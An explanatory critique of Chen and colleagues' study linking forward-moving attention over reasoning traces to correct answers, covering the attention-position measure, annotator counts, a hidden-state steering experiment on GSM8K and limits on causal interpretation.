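For each answer token $i$, they calculated the average position of its attention in the trace:

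$$y_i = \sum_j t_j\,\tilde P_{ij},$$

where $t_j$ is the position of trace token $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tilde P_{ij}$ is its share of the attention that goes to the trace. With four trace tokens at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 0.40. The reverse order gives 0.85.

In correct solutions, this average tended to move forward through the trace as the model wrote its answer. Attention also returned repeatedly to a few important steps, such as the problem's conditions and the conclusion. Three people judged whether one model's solutions showed this pattern, and the table counts the solutions on which they agreed.

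| Sample | Right, pattern present | Right, pattern absent | Wrong, pattern present | Wrong, pattern absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 |
| 50 right and 50 wrong solutions | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 |

The association is strong, but it does not show that forward-moving attention makes answers correct. A final answer often repeats the solution step by step, so attention would follow the order of the trace. Harder problems may produce both more errors and longer traces with more backtracking, which would disturb that order. These observations also cannot establish Chen and colleagues' interpretation that the pattern is a sign of the model's internal certainty.

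They also intervened on the model's hidden states. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states of correct solutions with an orderly attention pattern and those of incorrect solutions without one, then added it to the model's hidden states as it worked. The largest gain on GSM8K was 2.6 percentage points, from 85.8% to 88.4%. The same technique reached 87.5% when they didn't select solutions by attention pattern, so the selection contributed 0.9 points. Across all the main comparisons, it contributed between 0.6 and 1.4 points.

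The improvement in this experiment is evidence that the technique helps, but not that forward-moving attention is the reason, because the experiment did not make attention move forward while holding everything else fixed. The added difference separates correct from incorrect solutions in general, and the score used to select solutions also included other language models' judgments of which steps were right.

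In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model reached the right result in its trace after many reconsiderations but then gave a wrong final answer. A model can also give a right answer after a flawed trace if two mistakes cancel out, or it may recall the answer to a familiar problem and write steps that had no influence on it. Chen and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so their results do not show that the reasoning behind those answers was sound.
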